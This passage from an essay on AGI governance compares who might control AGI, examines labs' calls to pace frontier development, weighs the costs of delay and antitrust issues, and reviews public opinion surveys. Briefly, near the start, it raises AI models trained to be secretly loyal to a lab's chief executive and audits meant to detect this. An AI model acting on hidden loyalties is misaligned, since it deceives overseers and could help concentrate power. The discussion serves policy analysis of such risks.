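| A national government | Strong | Weak, unless courts and legislators share control |
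| An international body | Strong | Strong if no country can command it alone |
| Everyone | Some with open weights; little with access through a company | Some, though a state can buy far more computers |
| Nobody, for now | Strong if the ban holds | Strong if the ban holds; a secret state project would have no rivals |

In theory, an international licensing system with several labs does best, because neither a company nor a country could act alone, but it is also among the hardest to set up. In the meantime, the most practical protection is for each country to have different organizations build AGI, check it and hold the power to stop it. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that fit this approach, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. These measures would help under any of the five answers, so governments can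 start on them before choosing one.

In their safety proposals, the labs have paid less attention to this danger than to accidents. Amodei's June 2026 policy essay discusses the balance of power between state and society, but Amadori complains that it only "gestures vaguely" at seizures of power. Evaluators who check whether a lab follows its safety rules may not check whether its AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive.

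### Slowing down for humanity's sake

The labs long said they were building AGI to benefit humanity, but in 2026 many of the same people gave that as a reason to build it more slowly.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. More than 1,300 people have since signed it, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

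*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki went further. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Amodei's September essay makes both appeals to humanity. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that not building AI deprives people of such cures. He also argues that labs must slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

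Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the extra time achieves. Suppose AGI would save 20 million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, so on his figures removing a fortieth of the risk would be enough. But if the delay let a more careless developer take the lead, it could raise the risk by 0.25 points, adding another 20 million expected deaths. People who share the mission can disagree about these numbers, so agreeing on the mission doesn't settle how fast to build AGI.

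The appeal also serves the lab that makes it, which can cite the cures when it releases a model and the dangers when it asks for rules that bind its rivals. A lab's sacrifices are therefore better evidence than its statements, and so far they have been real but modest. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has finished checking the model. In November, shortly before Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

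Amodei's defence is that a leading lab can pull others towards safer habits. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the tactic but replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead this "race to the top", and that this encourages others to join both races.

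A lab that slows down alone may lose to its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. But if the labs agree on a common speed, they risk breaking antitrust law. Felstead lists agreements to restrict output among the main legal concerns, and Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver for such agreements. Governments should grant one only for agreements they can inspect, because a pact among the leading labs to slow down could also protect them from new competitors.

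### What the public wants

Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful AI development and don't want smarter-than-human AI that replaces them. American surveys from 2025 broadly support him. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. In a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

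The institute campaigns for a ban, and its question grouped people who want to wait for proof with people who want to stop for good. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up, and some might answer differently if the delay applied to a treatment they needed. But Gallup's question did mention slower development, and its majority was even larger.

These surveys show much more about how fast people want AI to be developed than about who they think should control it. Someone who wants strict safety rules could support a national regulator, a treaty or a company with good auditors, and might trust none of them with AGI. The surveys also cover only one country, while the labs promise to benefit all of humanity. Even so, if "strong public buy-in" means that most people agree to building superintelligence, the Americans surveyed in 2025 had not given it.
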